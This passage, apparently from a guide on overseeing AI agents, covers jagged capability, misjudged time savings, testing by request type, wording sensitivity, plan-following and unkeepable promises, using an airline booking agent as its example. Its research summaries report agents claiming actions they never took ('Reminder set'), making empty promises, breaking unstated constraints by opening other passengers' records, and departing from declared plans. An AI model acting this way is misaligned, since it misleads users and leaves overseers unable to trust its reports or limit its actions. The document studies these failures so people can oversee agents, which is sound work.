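The consultants knew this kind of work well, and their company uses similar cases to screen job applicants. But they had no record of how GPT-4 did on such cases, and OpenAI had given them no list of what it could and couldn't do. In their ordinary work, they could have made a short record themselves beforehand. The warm-up for the brand case was a similar problem about which sales channel to expand, with the same mix of spreadsheet and interviews. Someone who had just solved it by hand could have given it to GPT-4 and compared the answers.

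The experiment is good evidence that capable people can rely on an AI where it fails. It can't show how common such tasks are, because the researchers used only one and designed it to mislead people who relied on the AI. No consultant did both assignments, so none could compare how the AI performed on them.

### How far the boundary has moved

The list of tasks that GPT-4 passed and failed is a poor guide to what current agents can do. Dell'Acqua and colleagues write that any task may come within reach when a new model appears.

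Margondai and colleagues collect examples of how quickly scores have risen. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, experts in the relevant fields scored 65% in late 2023 and the best model scored 39%. Models passed the experts within about a year. On GAIA, which Rabanser and colleagues used to measure consistency, people scored 92% in 2023 and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. Agents' scores have since risen substantially. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a Google model reached the gold-medal standard, scoring 35 of 42 points on newly written problems.

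Progress has been slower elsewhere. Margondai and colleagues cite Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. They also warn that benchmark scores overstate how well models perform in practice, because some test questions appear in training data and companies often grade their own systems.

A 2026 model might well solve the brand case, but the consultants' difficulty remains, because an overseer who gets a stronger agent doesn't learn which tasks it still can't do.

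### Why a good average isn't enough

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans turns this difficulty into mathematics. He imagines tasks laid out along a line, with similar tasks close together. His assumptions are:

- The AI knows the correct answer at points scattered at random along the line.
- The correct answer drifts randomly from one task to the next, so the further apart two tasks are, the less the answer to one reveals about the other.
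- Between known points, the AI gives the best estimate it can.
- The user can't see where the known points are.

For a task $x$ between known points $a$ and $b$, the AI's expected squared error is

$$\sigma^2(x) = \frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}$$

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap.

Gans compares the line to a bridge whose planks sag between pylons. Suppose the bridge alternates between 2-meter and 8-meter spans. The average span is 5 meters, but a person crossing the bridge covers 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span under her feet is $0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8$ meters. If she can safely cross only spans under 6 meters, she would be wrong to rely on the 5-meter average. The effect is larger when the points are placed randomly, and the gap around a typical task is then twice the average gap.

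Doubling the number of pylons cuts the spans to 1 and 4 meters. The bridge sags less everywhere, but the walker still spends 80% of her time on the long spans. In the same way, a new model can beat the old one on every benchmark and still surprise people.

A user gains $1 - \sigma^2(x)/q$ by relying on the AI for task $x$ and 0 by doing without it, where $\sigma^2(x)$ is the AI's error on that task and $q$ is her tolerance for error, which is small if mistakes are serious or hard to spot. With $\lambda$ known points per unit of length, the average error is $1/(3\lambda)$, so relying on the AI for everything is worthwhile only when $q$ is at least that large. Gans calls the ratio of tolerance to average error $R$. His formulas give the following values for a user who relies on the AI for every task and for one who can see which tasks are reliable and uses it only for those.

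| Tolerance divided by average error ($R$) | Gain per task, AI used for everything | Gain per task, AI used only where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

In the top row, a user who can't tell which tasks the AI does well should not use it, but she would benefit from using it if she could tell. In the bottom row, the AI is so good for her purposes that knowing which tasks it does well would barely help her. Since $R$ falls as mistakes become more serious, the same agent can be in the bottom row for drafting replies and in the top row for issuing refunds. An airline with a limited testing budget should spend it on the refunds.

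No real overseer can know exactly which tasks the agent does reliably, so the last column shows the most that testing could achieve. The claim that scaling leaves the jaggedness in place also depends on new knowledge arriving at random. A developer who looked for the longest gaps and filled them would make the model more even, and Gans treats this as a separate way to improve it.

A benchmark's average score can mislead a user when its mix of tasks differs from the mix in her own work. Gans acknowledges that a benchmark whose tasks matched her work would give her the right average. An overseer therefore has reason to draw her tests from her own records rather than trust a published score, though even the right average wouldn't tell her which tasks to withhold from the agent.

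Gans finds that when tasks differ in many ways, even a sophisticated user learns slowly which tasks the AI can do, because testing it on one task gives little information about most others.

### Misjudging what the agent saves

An agent may be able to do a task without saving anyone time, because someone has to write the instruction and check the result. People are also bad at judging whether using an agent will save time.

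In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, 2,691 people took part in experiments with 24 short tasks, such as adding 27 and 56 or naming five Olympic medalists. One group predicted how long it would take to do tasks alone and with a chatbot. Another group did the tasks, some alone and some with the chatbot.

| | Alone | With AI | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
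| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

The predictions were about right for working alone but off by half for working with AI, and the time actually saved was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. On the easier version of each task, people with the chatbot took 10 seconds longer than people without it. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average, even though 41% of prompts were copies of the instructions.

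Practice didn't correct the mistake. In another experiment, people who had to use AI for two tasks chose it for 44.5% of the easy tasks that followed, compared with 27.7% for people who had started on their own. The first group was also more likely to believe that AI saved time.

These tasks were trivial, but professionals can also misjudge how much AI helps them with work they know. In 2025, METR, which publishes the time horizons mentioned earlier, recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who brought 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. According to *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026), the developers expected AI to make them more than 20% faster and still believed afterwards that it had saved them time, but they took 19% longer with it.

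That result is about early-2025 tools, and the tools have improved. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that the returning developers now took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no gain, but METR thinks the tools probably did speed developers up, and that the gain could be much higher among the people and tasks missing from the study. Developers have a reason to leave out tasks they would hate to do without AI, since the experiment might forbid them to use it.

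The developers' forecasts had some discrimination, meaning they partly separated the tasks AI sped up more from those it sped up less, although the 2025 trial had found their calibration poor. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

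People still report much larger gains in their own work than these trials measured. When METR (2026) surveyed users of AI tools in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of how much more valuable AI made their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. The survey covered different people and work from the trials, so error doesn't explain the whole gap, but METR doubts that the gains are as large as respondents reported.

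A wrong belief about what the agent can do also changes how people supervise it. In Qi and Wang's mathematical model, a person divides limited time among projects and puts less effort into each one as the AI gets better. A stronger AI improves their joint results if she judges it correctly, but if she overrates it, she cuts her effort too much, and over some range a stronger AI makes the results worse.

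More errors can get through with a more accurate agent if people check its work less. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 bookings wrong, and a clerk who checks them all catches 80% of the errors, so 4 get through. The next agent gets only 10 wrong, but the clerk is so impressed that she checks only one booking in five. She catches one or two errors, so 8 or 9 get through. Qi and Wang offer a theory but no data on how often this happens. A clerk who knew the new agent's error rate could decide how much checking it still needed.

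### Testing one type of work at a time

The evidence supports a procedure that needs no special tools:

1. Take a few weeks of real requests and sort them into types by what the agent has to do, rather than by how hard they look.
2. For each type, pick about ten past cases with known correct outcomes, and have the agent redo them on a copy of the booking system.
3. Check what the agent changed in the records as well as its final message.
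4. Time a few cases of each type with the agent, including the instruction and the checking, and a few without it.
5. Where a type passes, test near neighbors, meaning cases that differ from the passing ones in a single respect.
6. Where a type gives mixed results, look for what the failures share, split the type, and test again with new cases.
7. Repeat the tests when the model, its tools or the work changes.

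Suppose the airline's supervisor tests six types of request, ten cases each:

| Type of request | Correct |
|---|---|
| Adding a bag | 10 of 10 |
| Correcting a name | 10 of 10 |
| Choosing a seat | 10 of 10 |
| Moving a flight | 10 of 10 |
| Refunding a canceled flight | 10 of 10 |
| Rebooking after a missed connection | 4 of 10 |
| All types together | 54 of 60 |

The agent succeeded 90% of the time overall, but it isn't equally reliable on every type of task. If it had a 90% chance of success on each type, the chance that it would score 4 or less on any of the six would be under one in a thousand.

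The 90% doesn't even predict the agent's overall success rate, because that depends on the mix of requests. If the rates in the table are right and missed connections make up 2% of requests on an ordinary day, the agent will succeed on about 99% of requests. If storms raise that share to half, it will succeed on 70%. A supervisor who has only the 90% figure will be too pessimistic on most days and far too optimistic on stormy days, when travelers most need help. With the results by type, she can send missed connections to her staff and leave the rest to the agent.

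Ten successes out of ten are still compatible with a failure rate of about 26%, by the same reasoning that applied to streaks of successes, so she shouldn't be too confident because of the perfect scores. Ten tests will expose a type of task on which the agent usually fails, but they can't distinguish a type it does well from one it does extremely well. She should run more tests on refunds than on seat choices, because refund errors cost money.

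Ten different cases are also better for this purpose than ten runs of one case, because they show whether the skill covers the whole type of task. Running two or three of them several times would measure how much the agent varies on a single case.

### Near neighbors

A type is only a guess about which tasks belong together. In Gans's model, a correct answer is good evidence about nearby tasks and poor evidence about distant ones, but nobody can see the distances. The supervisor can probe these distances by changing one detail of a task at a time. If the agent can move one adult's flight, she tries a booking for two adults, then one for an adult with an infant, one paid for partly with points, and one made by a travel agency. If the agent fails on the infant booking, she splits "moving a flight" into two types and tests each separately.

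The same approach can help with a type of task the agent often fails. Looking through the ten missed connections, she might notice that all six failures involved a flight on a partner airline, while the four successes involved only the airline's own flights. She could then keep back only the cases with partner flights.

The pattern could also be a coincidence. If she compared 20 unrelated features of the bookings, each present in six of the ten cases, the chance that at least one would match the failures exactly would be about 9%, and near matches would be much more common. Because she found the pattern in these ten cases, she needs to test it on new missed connections, some with partner flights and some without, before she relies on it.

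### Predicting tasks nobody has tested

New kinds of request will always turn up. One way to forecast them is to describe each task by what it demands, such as how many passengers it involves or how many sources the agent has to reconcile, and to estimate from past tests how much each demand lowers the chance of success. A common form is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = c - \sum_k w_k d_k$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $d_k$ is how much of demand $k$ the task involves, $w_k$ is how much that demand hurts this agent, and $c$ sets the chance when there are no demands. Unlike in the one-ability model that Dreyfuss and Raux borrowed, an agent can be good at one demand and bad at another, so the forecast can be jagged too.

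Suppose the tests give $c = 4.5$, with a penalty of 3 for a partner airline and 0.5 for each extra passenger. The forecast chance of success is 99% for one traveler on the airline's own flights, 95% for a family of four, and 82% for one traveler with a partner flight. For a family of four with a partner flight, which the supervisor has never tested, it is 50%.

That last number depends on the demands adding up smoothly, and jagged capability is a reason to doubt that they do. The agent might handle partner flights and families separately but fail every time they occur together. Leaving out a relevant demand also makes the forecast unreliable. The researchers designed the consultants' brand case to be about as complex as the shoe project, but the brand case had a spreadsheet that looked complete and notes that contradicted it. Only a forecaster who rated tasks for hidden contradictions would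 have predicted the trouble.

Simple methods can be hard to beat. In one part of the *SearchHorizonBench* comparison, it was hard to improve on past success rates by type. Before trusting a formula based on task demands, the supervisor can fit it without one type of request, use it to forecast that type, and compare its Brier score with that of the plain success rate. If the formula scores worse, it may still help the supervisor choose what to test next.

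## Checking how the wording of an instruction changes what the agent does

An overseer who tests an agent on real cases sees only how it responds to the wording in those cases. The airline's agent may rebook a traveler who wrote "Please move my Thursday flight to Friday morning" but fail to rebook one who wrote "need fri am instead of thurs, thx".

Rule-based automation doesn't have this problem. Someone who types "remove notes.txt" at a Unix command line gets the same error every time, because the command is called "rm". Once she learns the right word, it always works. A pilot who wants to fly at 29,000 feet dials in that number, and there is no other way to phrase the instruction.

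A language model accepts any phrasing, so it never rejects an unknown command. But it responds to the exact tokens it receives, and "NYC" and "New York City" are different tokens. As with repeated runs, a small early difference can send the agent down another path. Two instructions that mean the same to a person can lead to different actions for three reasons:

- **Surface form.** The words differ, although a careful reader would take both as the same request.
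- **Missing detail.** The instruction leaves something open, and the agent fills the gap itself, in a way that may depend on the wording.
- **Context.** The same instruction arrives after a long exchange, and the model's input includes all of it.

### Different words for the same request

Researchers first studied the effect of wording by varying prompt format, such as line breaks, punctuation and capital letters. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues showed that format alone could shift a model's accuracy by tens of percentage points (cited in Zhang and Guo, 2026). Most of that early work looked at single answers, whereas Zhang and Guo followed agents over several steps in *AgentDiff*.

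Researchers ran ten models on math problems and on questions that require combining documents, then changed each question in two ways. Some changes altered the wording, by paraphrasing the question or swapping in synonyms. Others altered the presentation, by reordering sentences, reformatting the text or adding an irrelevant sentence. Changing the wording altered the final answer about 20 percentage points more often than changing the presentation, even after the researchers matched the two groups for how much text had changed. Without the Qwen models, the gap was 11 points.

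In another 1,800 runs with a different model, changing the wording usually did not change the first action, but the agent's reasoning drifted from the second step onward. An overseer who checks only the first action would miss this.

The measured gap may be larger than the real one, because one small model wrote the paraphrases and another checked that they kept the meaning. Any mistakes they made would count as sensitivity to wording. Most of the agents also ran on small models. Ordinary variation between runs can't explain the gap, since it affects both kinds of change.

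Rabanser and colleagues tested stronger models on realistic tasks. They had GPT-4o write five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and missing capitals. Their measure, prompt robustness, divides the agent's accuracy on the rewordings by its accuracy on the original instructions and caps the result at 1:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on rewordings}}{\text{accuracy on originals}},\ 1\right)$$

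An agent that completes 80% of the original tasks and 60% of the reworded ones scores 0.75.

When instructions were reworded, most of the leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on the open-ended GAIA questions. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tools allow only a few valid sequences of actions, which limits the effect of a slight misreading, while on GAIA a misreading can lead to a different web search and have a growing effect on later steps. The newest models did modestly better.

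The researchers also simulated failures such as timeouts and server errors in 20% of tool calls, and most models scored close to 1 on the equivalent ratio. They call it counterintuitive that models handle technical failures well but do worse when a request is rephrased.

The comparison is less even than it looks, because every reworded task began with a changed instruction, while the agent would see few of the tool failures. In the published pseudocode, the software around each tool retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. Only $0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 10.5\%$ of failures would remain after the retries, so the agent would see an error on about 2% of its calls.

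The cap at 1 also pushes scores down. If an agent isn't sensitive to wording, chance will make its accuracy on the rewordings a little higher half the time and a little lower the other half, but the cap reduces any score above 1 to 1. With 26 tasks, five runs under each condition and 60% success throughout, such an agent would average about 0.96.

### Studies that found little change

Other researchers found that rewording their tests had little effect. In *ManagerBench* (2025), which gives models scenarios where an operational goal conflicts with safety, paraphrasing the goals changed four models' scores by at most about 5 points. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) compares four models' choices on 262 prompts and their paraphrases, and reports no statistically reliable shift. The paper adds that this doesn't show arbitrary rewording has no effect.

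Both tests measure which way a model leans in a described situation. But an agent takes many steps, and *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) points out that a misreading can affect later actions. An average can also stay the same while individual answers change in opposite directions.

*Read and Ignore* (2026) suggests another way to reconcile the results, which is that rewording a prompt changes an agent's narrow behaviors but not its broad ones. The agents in that study directed themselves in public-service scenarios such as health care and education. Under every wording, one model kept producing documents without stopping, for example, and another kept rereading files and wrote none. Narrower behaviors varied. Under some wordings, one model spent 2.7 to 3.7 turns per run on what the paper calls boundary probing, and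 under others it spent almost none. In the education scenario, Qwen2.5-7B stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs under the original prompt, in none under one rewording and in all of them under another.

An overseer often cares most about a narrow behavior, such as whether the agent checks a traveler's identity. That behavior may change with the wording of an instruction even if the agent's success rate stays the same.

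### Details that the instruction leaves open

Leaving details out of an instruction seems to change an agent's behavior more than changing the instruction's surface form. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 computer tasks with complete instructions and made six variants of each, leaving the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. They ran five models in each of four harnesses (the software that runs the loop around the model), for a total of 20,160 runs, and judged every result against the complete instruction.

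| What was unclear | Change compared with the complete instruction |
|---|---|
| The goal, such as what to produce | Completed tasks fell by 57 percentage points |
| The context, such as which source to trust | Runs used about 66,600 more tokens, with no gain in success |
| The constraints, such as which files are off limits | Completed tasks fell by 2 points, and runs that kept to the constraints fell by 73 |

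An unclear goal mostly leads to unfinished work, which an overseer can see, while an unclear constraint leads to finished work that broke a rule, which is harder to notice. If the airline's supervisor forgets to mention that agents may not open other passengers' records, an agent may open them while changing a flight, and the result will still look fine.

The 73 points aren't an estimate of how often this happens in ordinary work. The researchers gave the agents tools that broke the constraints, and they held agents to rules that some of the instructions never mentioned, which an agent can't be expected to know. But the result shows that these agents rarely took the cautious route when nobody had ruled out the other one.

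Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found cases in which the user and the agent interpreted an instruction differently, and both interpretations were reasonable. One agent, asked to make Times New Roman the default font, changed the default for the open document, while the test required a change for all future documents. Another agent, asked to add a note to a slide, added a comment, while the test required speaker notes.

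The researchers then tried three remedies. They rewrote the instructions to state what counted as success, told the agent to try again after a failure, or had a simulated user explain what was wrong. The agent could retry up to five times. The table gives the share of tasks each agent completed on all three repeats.

| Model | Original instruction | Clarified instruction | Told only that it failed | Told what was wrong |
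|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

For GPT-5 and Claude, one attempt with a clear instruction did slightly better than repeated attempts with a vague one. For Kimi, retrying helped more.

These gains are probably larger than a real user would see. A model wrote the clarified instructions after reading the code that graded the tasks, which specified exactly what would pass. Some of the clarifications corrected faults in the test rather than vague language. In one task, the user asked for five addresses but the grader accepted only three, and the clarified instruction asked for three. The simulated user also had information about every failure, whereas a real user has to notice a failure first.

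Rewriting an instruction to make it clearer can also introduce errors. The researchers had to correct 25 of the 361 rewritten instructions by hand, because the task had become impossible in 20 cases and trivial in 5. One rewrite asked the agent to darken a slide image that the user had wanted brighter.

### What people forget to say

Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied what people leave out of their questions. They collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a deep research agent, a program that searches for sources and writes a cited report. In 203 cases, a researcher reworded a question after reading an answer, and in 176 of these the final version contained information missing from the first. The first version lacked the scope, such as a period or place, in 45% of those 176 cases, a precise technical term in 37%, and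 a preference about the answer in 33%.

Three people is a very small sample, and the logs record what they wrote, not how they expected the agent to interpret it. Some may have worked out what they wanted only after seeing the first answer.

Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of detail from standard research questions, for instance by replacing "NSAIDs" with "pain relievers", and gave both versions to three agents. Answers to the vaguer questions covered significantly less of what the full questions asked for. The researchers could check citations for two of the agents, and these were about as accurate as before. An overseer who checks only whether the sources support the claims would therefore not notice that a report answers a different question.

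The agents' searches drew less on the user's words and more on what the model had learned in training. Like a new employee, the agent guesses what was meant, but the overseer doesn't know what the agent will base its guess on.

### Whether the agent asks

An agent could avoid guessing by asking. Huang and colleagues estimated how much its questions would help. They marked each run in which the agent asked for missing information, and replaced the result of that run with the agent's average success on the complete instruction:

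$$\text{gain} = \text{average of } C\,(F - J)$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, $J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $F$ is the success rate with the complete instruction. If an agent asks in 40% of runs, all of those runs fail, and it would succeed in 70% of them with the complete instruction, the gain is 28 percentage points. If it asks in 2% of runs, the gain can't exceed 2 points.

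By this estimate, answering the agents' questions would let them finish incomplete work but would not prevent most constraint violations. This is probably because an agent has to stop when it doesn't know what to produce, but has no reason to stop when it doesn't know about a rule. The estimate assumes that the user's reply supplies all the missing information, so real gains would probably be smaller.

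An agent that asks about everything is no better, because people stop reading its questions. *CLEAT* (2026) therefore measures separately how often an agent asks when an instruction is vague and how often it correctly judges whether to ask. Methods that asked at similar rates differed substantially in how often they judged correctly. An overseer can measure both by including complete and incomplete requests in her tests.

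She shouldn't rely on the agent's questions to prevent anything that must not happen. For software work, *Asking What Matters* (2026) lists the details that requests often omit: the environment, the expected behavior and the constraints on how to do the job. The airline could write a similar list for bookings in an afternoon. Constraints should come first, because agents are least likely to bring them up when they are missing.

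### What came before the instruction

An agent's next action depends on the whole record, of which the instruction is only a part. The agent can't interpret "Cancel the other one too" without the earlier messages. Less obviously, if a traveler argues about a refund for half an hour and then asks for a seat change in the same words as everyone else, the argument can also affect what the agent does.

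There is little evidence on long exchanges. Rabanser and colleagues describe Microsoft's Bing Chat in early 2023. Its manner drifted in long conversations, sometimes into hostility, and it tried to convince one user that he was unhappy in his marriage. Microsoft limited the length of conversations. These are anecdotes about an old chatbot, and they don't show how much a current agent drifts during a long task.

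The supervisor can test whether a long session changes how the agent handles a request. She gives it the same request in a new session and at the end of a saved long one, several times each. If the results differ, she can have the software start a new session for each request.

### Testing an instruction

A test for surface form takes more care, because ordinary variation between runs looks just like an effect of wording.

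1. Choose past cases with known correct outcomes, including some that matter a lot.
2. Write three to five rewordings of each instruction, in the way that different users would put it.
3. Have someone else check that each rewording asks for the same thing, and discard any that don't.
4. Run the original and each rewording several times from the same starting state. Run a second batch of the original as a control.
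5. Record whether the run succeeded and whether it included the steps that matter, such as the identity check.
6. Compare the wordings task by task.

The third step is easy to skip, but a rewording can change the task. One published rewording in the study by Rabanser and colleagues replaced "the capital city of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located" with "paris", so the agent no longer had to work out which city was meant. Software that compares texts for similarity won't catch every such change. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026), a study of instructions for robots, screened rewordings with both a similarity score and a language model, and the language model accounted for 115 of the 118 rejections. One rewording scored 0.93 out of 1 for similarity even though it used "drop" where the robot should place an object carefully.

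Suppose the supervisor runs one case ten times with each of two wordings, and the agent succeeds 8 times with the first and 5 times with the second. This looks like an effect of wording. Fisher's exact test asks how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large. If wording made no difference, the 13 successes would be spread at random over the 20 runs, and the probability of exactly this split would be

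$$\frac{\binom{10}{8}\binom{10}{5}}{\binom{20}{13}} \approx 0.146$$

Adding the more extreme splits, 9 to 4 and 10 to 3, gives 0.175. Counting the same gaps in the other direction doubles that to 0.35. A gap of three or more would therefore turn up about one time in three even if the wording had no effect, so the result is not evidence that wording matters, but it doesn't show that wording is harmless either. The same success rates would give a probability of about 0.10 over 20 runs each and about 0.03 over 30 runs each.

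Comparing averages can also hide a real effect. Suppose she tries two wordings on 50 cases, five times each, and every case either always succeeds or always fails with a given wording:

| | Succeeds with wording B | Fails with wording B |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds with wording A** | 30 cases | 10 cases |
| **Fails with wording A** | 10 cases | 0 cases |

The outcome of 20 of the 50 cases depends on whether the agent gets wording A or wording B. The ratio of their accuracies is 1 and doesn't show this, because both wordings succeed on 80% of cases. Perhaps A fails on group bookings and B on bookings paid for with points.

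McNemar's test, which Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used to compare instructions, starts from such a table. It takes the number of cases that only one wording solves, $b$, and the number that only the other solves, $c$, and calculates

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

A value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. If 12 cases improved with a new wording and 2 got worse, the value would be $100/14 \approx 7.1$, and she could conclude that the new wording is better overall. In the table above, $b$ and $c$ are both 10, so the value is 0. The test only checks whether one wording is better than the other, and here neither is. To find out whether wording matters at all, she has to look at the 20 cases that changed.

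She also needs the control batch to show how many cases would have changed anyway. If the agent had an 80% chance of success on every case and she ran each wording only once, about 16 of 50 results would differ between two runs of the same wording, so 20 changes would mean little. If a case goes from five successes in five runs to none, chance is an unlikely explanation, and it can't explain 20 such cases.

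Once she has found cases that depend on wording, she can add the missing details and run all the versions again. If the agent now does the same thing for every version, it had been guessing at those details, and the fuller instruction fixes the problem. If its actions still differ, the cause is probably the phrasing itself. She can then have the software build the instruction from fixed fields, such as booking number, old flight and new date, so that the agent always gets the same sentence. Travelers will still write however they like, so a person or a program has to fill in the fields, and that step needs testing too.

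## Using what the agent says about its plan, its reasoning and its chances

The supervisor's tests so far have relied on watching the agent from outside, but the agent also produces text about itself. It can list its planned steps, write out its reasoning, promise to follow up, and estimate its probability of success. This text takes little effort to obtain and often arrives before the agent acts, while there is still time to step in. It is still only a forecast, which an overseer can score for accuracy like any other.

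### Why a plan doesn't settle the actions

Suppose the airline's agent presents this plan for moving a traveler to Friday morning:

1. Look up the booking.
2. Search for Friday morning flights.
3. Select the best option.
4. Change the booking and send a confirmation.

An ordinary program would carry out four such lines in order. For an agent, the plan is text in the record that the model receives on each pass through the loop. It makes some actions more likely but rules none out. If the search finds no morning flights, the agent has to depart from the plan, and the plan doesn't show whether it will offer an afternoon flight, try a partner airline or ask the traveler. The third step is vague even if everything goes well, because "best" could mean cheapest or fastest. A supervisor who approves this plan can forecast which tools the agent will use, but not how much it will charge.

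Agents also break plans they are told to follow. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that fixes software bugs, using four models and eight variations of a plan. A standard plan helped the agents fix more bugs, and periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations. Without a plan, the agents fell back on habits from training, which were often incomplete or inconsistently applied. They did worse with a poor plan than with no plan. These plans came with the instructions, so the results may differ for plans that an agent writes itself.

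To use a plan as a forecast, an overseer needs a way to score it. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) has a language model compare the declared plan with the run, step by step. Retries and extra actions don't count against the agent unless they replace a planned step. If the agent openly revises its plan, the model scores the run against the new version. This is a fair test of whether an agent does what it announces, but it is too lenient for an overseer who approved only the first version. The agent could follow its revised plan and still surprise her, so she should also score the run against the version she approved.

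### Plans drawn from earlier runs

As described earlier, giving agents the same plan on every run did not reliably help. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also tried plans based on several earlier runs of a task. Software compared those runs, noted what had worked and what kept going wrong, and wrote a plan. The researchers then refined the plan using the next runs. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed on all three attempts. All the runs used the clarified instructions.

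| Model | No plan supplied | Plan from earlier runs | Refined plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 61.8% | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38.2% | 43.5% | 42.4% |

GPT-5 improved with each round. Claude got worse at first, then returned to about its starting level after the refinement. The researchers suspect that the software's notes on Claude's runs were incomplete, because Claude tends to solve tasks by writing code and the software had trouble detecting the code's effects. Kimi's average success rate rose by only about one percentage point after the first round, while the share of tasks it completed every time rose by five points. The plan seems to have made Kimi more consistent but not much more capable, which is still useful to someone trying to predict what it will do.

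The software had a record of which earlier runs had succeeded because the benchmark grades them, but an airline would have to grade its own. It could then save the steps from rebookings that ended correctly and supply them as the plan for similar requests. Those steps would have a track record, unlike a plan the agent has just invented.

### What people make of a plan

Some systems ask a person to approve the agent's plan before it acts. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how well this works with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5 that handled six simulated everyday tasks. Depending on their group, participants could edit the plan, check and correct each action, do both, or do neither. All of them said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

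The researchers chose three tasks where the agent's plan was flawed and three where it was sound. The table covers the 63 people who could not change anything. Its trust figures are based on how often people trusted sound plans and distrusted flawed ones.

| Task | Agent's plan | People who trusted the plan | Runs with a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
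| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights to Amsterdam and back | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, people trusted the flawed plans 86% of the time and the sound ones 87% of the time, so their trust was almost useless for telling sound plans from flawed ones.

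The plan's quality also didn't consistently predict the result. The currency plan put both exchanges into one step, and because the agent took one action per step, it skipped one of them every time. But the agent usually paid the credit card bill correctly despite a flawed plan, and it usually chose an itinerary for the trip to Japan that didn't match the request, even though that plan was sound. Across all the groups, the worst plans reliably predicted failure, with the agent succeeding on 2% of those tasks. But it succeeded only slightly more often with the best plans (67%) than with middling ones (59%).

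Letting people edit the agent's plans made the plans worse on average, mostly because people spoiled sound ones. When nobody checked its individual actions, the agent set the alarm correctly 95% of the time with its own plan and 75% with an edited one. Editing did turn failure into success on the currency task in about one case in ten. Checking each action raised the success rate on the trip to Japan from 6% to 23%, because participants could reject the wrong itinerary when the agent proposed it. Neither editing plans nor checking actions made people's trust more accurate, and doing both was more tiring.

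The success rates are a poor guide to current agents, which are far more capable than GPT-3.5. Participants also had little at stake, earning a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result. The trust figures will probably stay relevant for longer, because they concern how people read a tidy list of steps, and newer models write tidier lists.

A plan may be more useful for exposing a misunderstanding than for forecasting the run. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes software developers who draft plans with an agent to make sure it has identified the key requirements. A supervisor who reads "search for Thursday flights" can correct the agent at once if the day is wrong. But she can't correct an assumption that the plan doesn't mention, such as that the morning ends at ten. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and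 colleagues, 2026) lists such assumptions among the difficulties people face when checking an agent's work from a record of its steps. Users' ideas of what counts as correct also changed.

Reading a plan while the agent acts is even harder. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched the agent's live actions beside its written plan. Eight said they switched back and forth between the two, and they often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly.

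### Promises the agent can't keep

An agent may also promise to act after the conversation ends. A traveler asks to be told if a seat opens on a full flight, and the agent replies, "I'll let you know as soon as one does." If the agent runs only when someone writes to it, it can't follow up on its own. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call this an empty commitment, a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out.

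An overseer can predict that such a promise will fail from the agent's setup alone, without knowing anything about the model. The agent may lack the tool it needs, as when it promises an email but can't send one. It may not be running at the time it names. Or the promise may depend on other people, as in "a colleague will call you back", when the agent has no way to contact them.

Tang and colleagues used 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning," to test how often agents make empty promises. They also counted replies that reported an action the agent hadn't taken, such as "Reminder set", and promises the agent could have kept but didn't use the necessary tool to carry out. The table gives the combined failure rate for four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. These models weren't told what they could do after the conversation.

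| What the agent had | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Basic tools, such as a clock and a document search | 32.8% |
| Basic tools and a scheduler | 14.8% |
| Basic tools and a memory that lasts between conversations | 28.8% |
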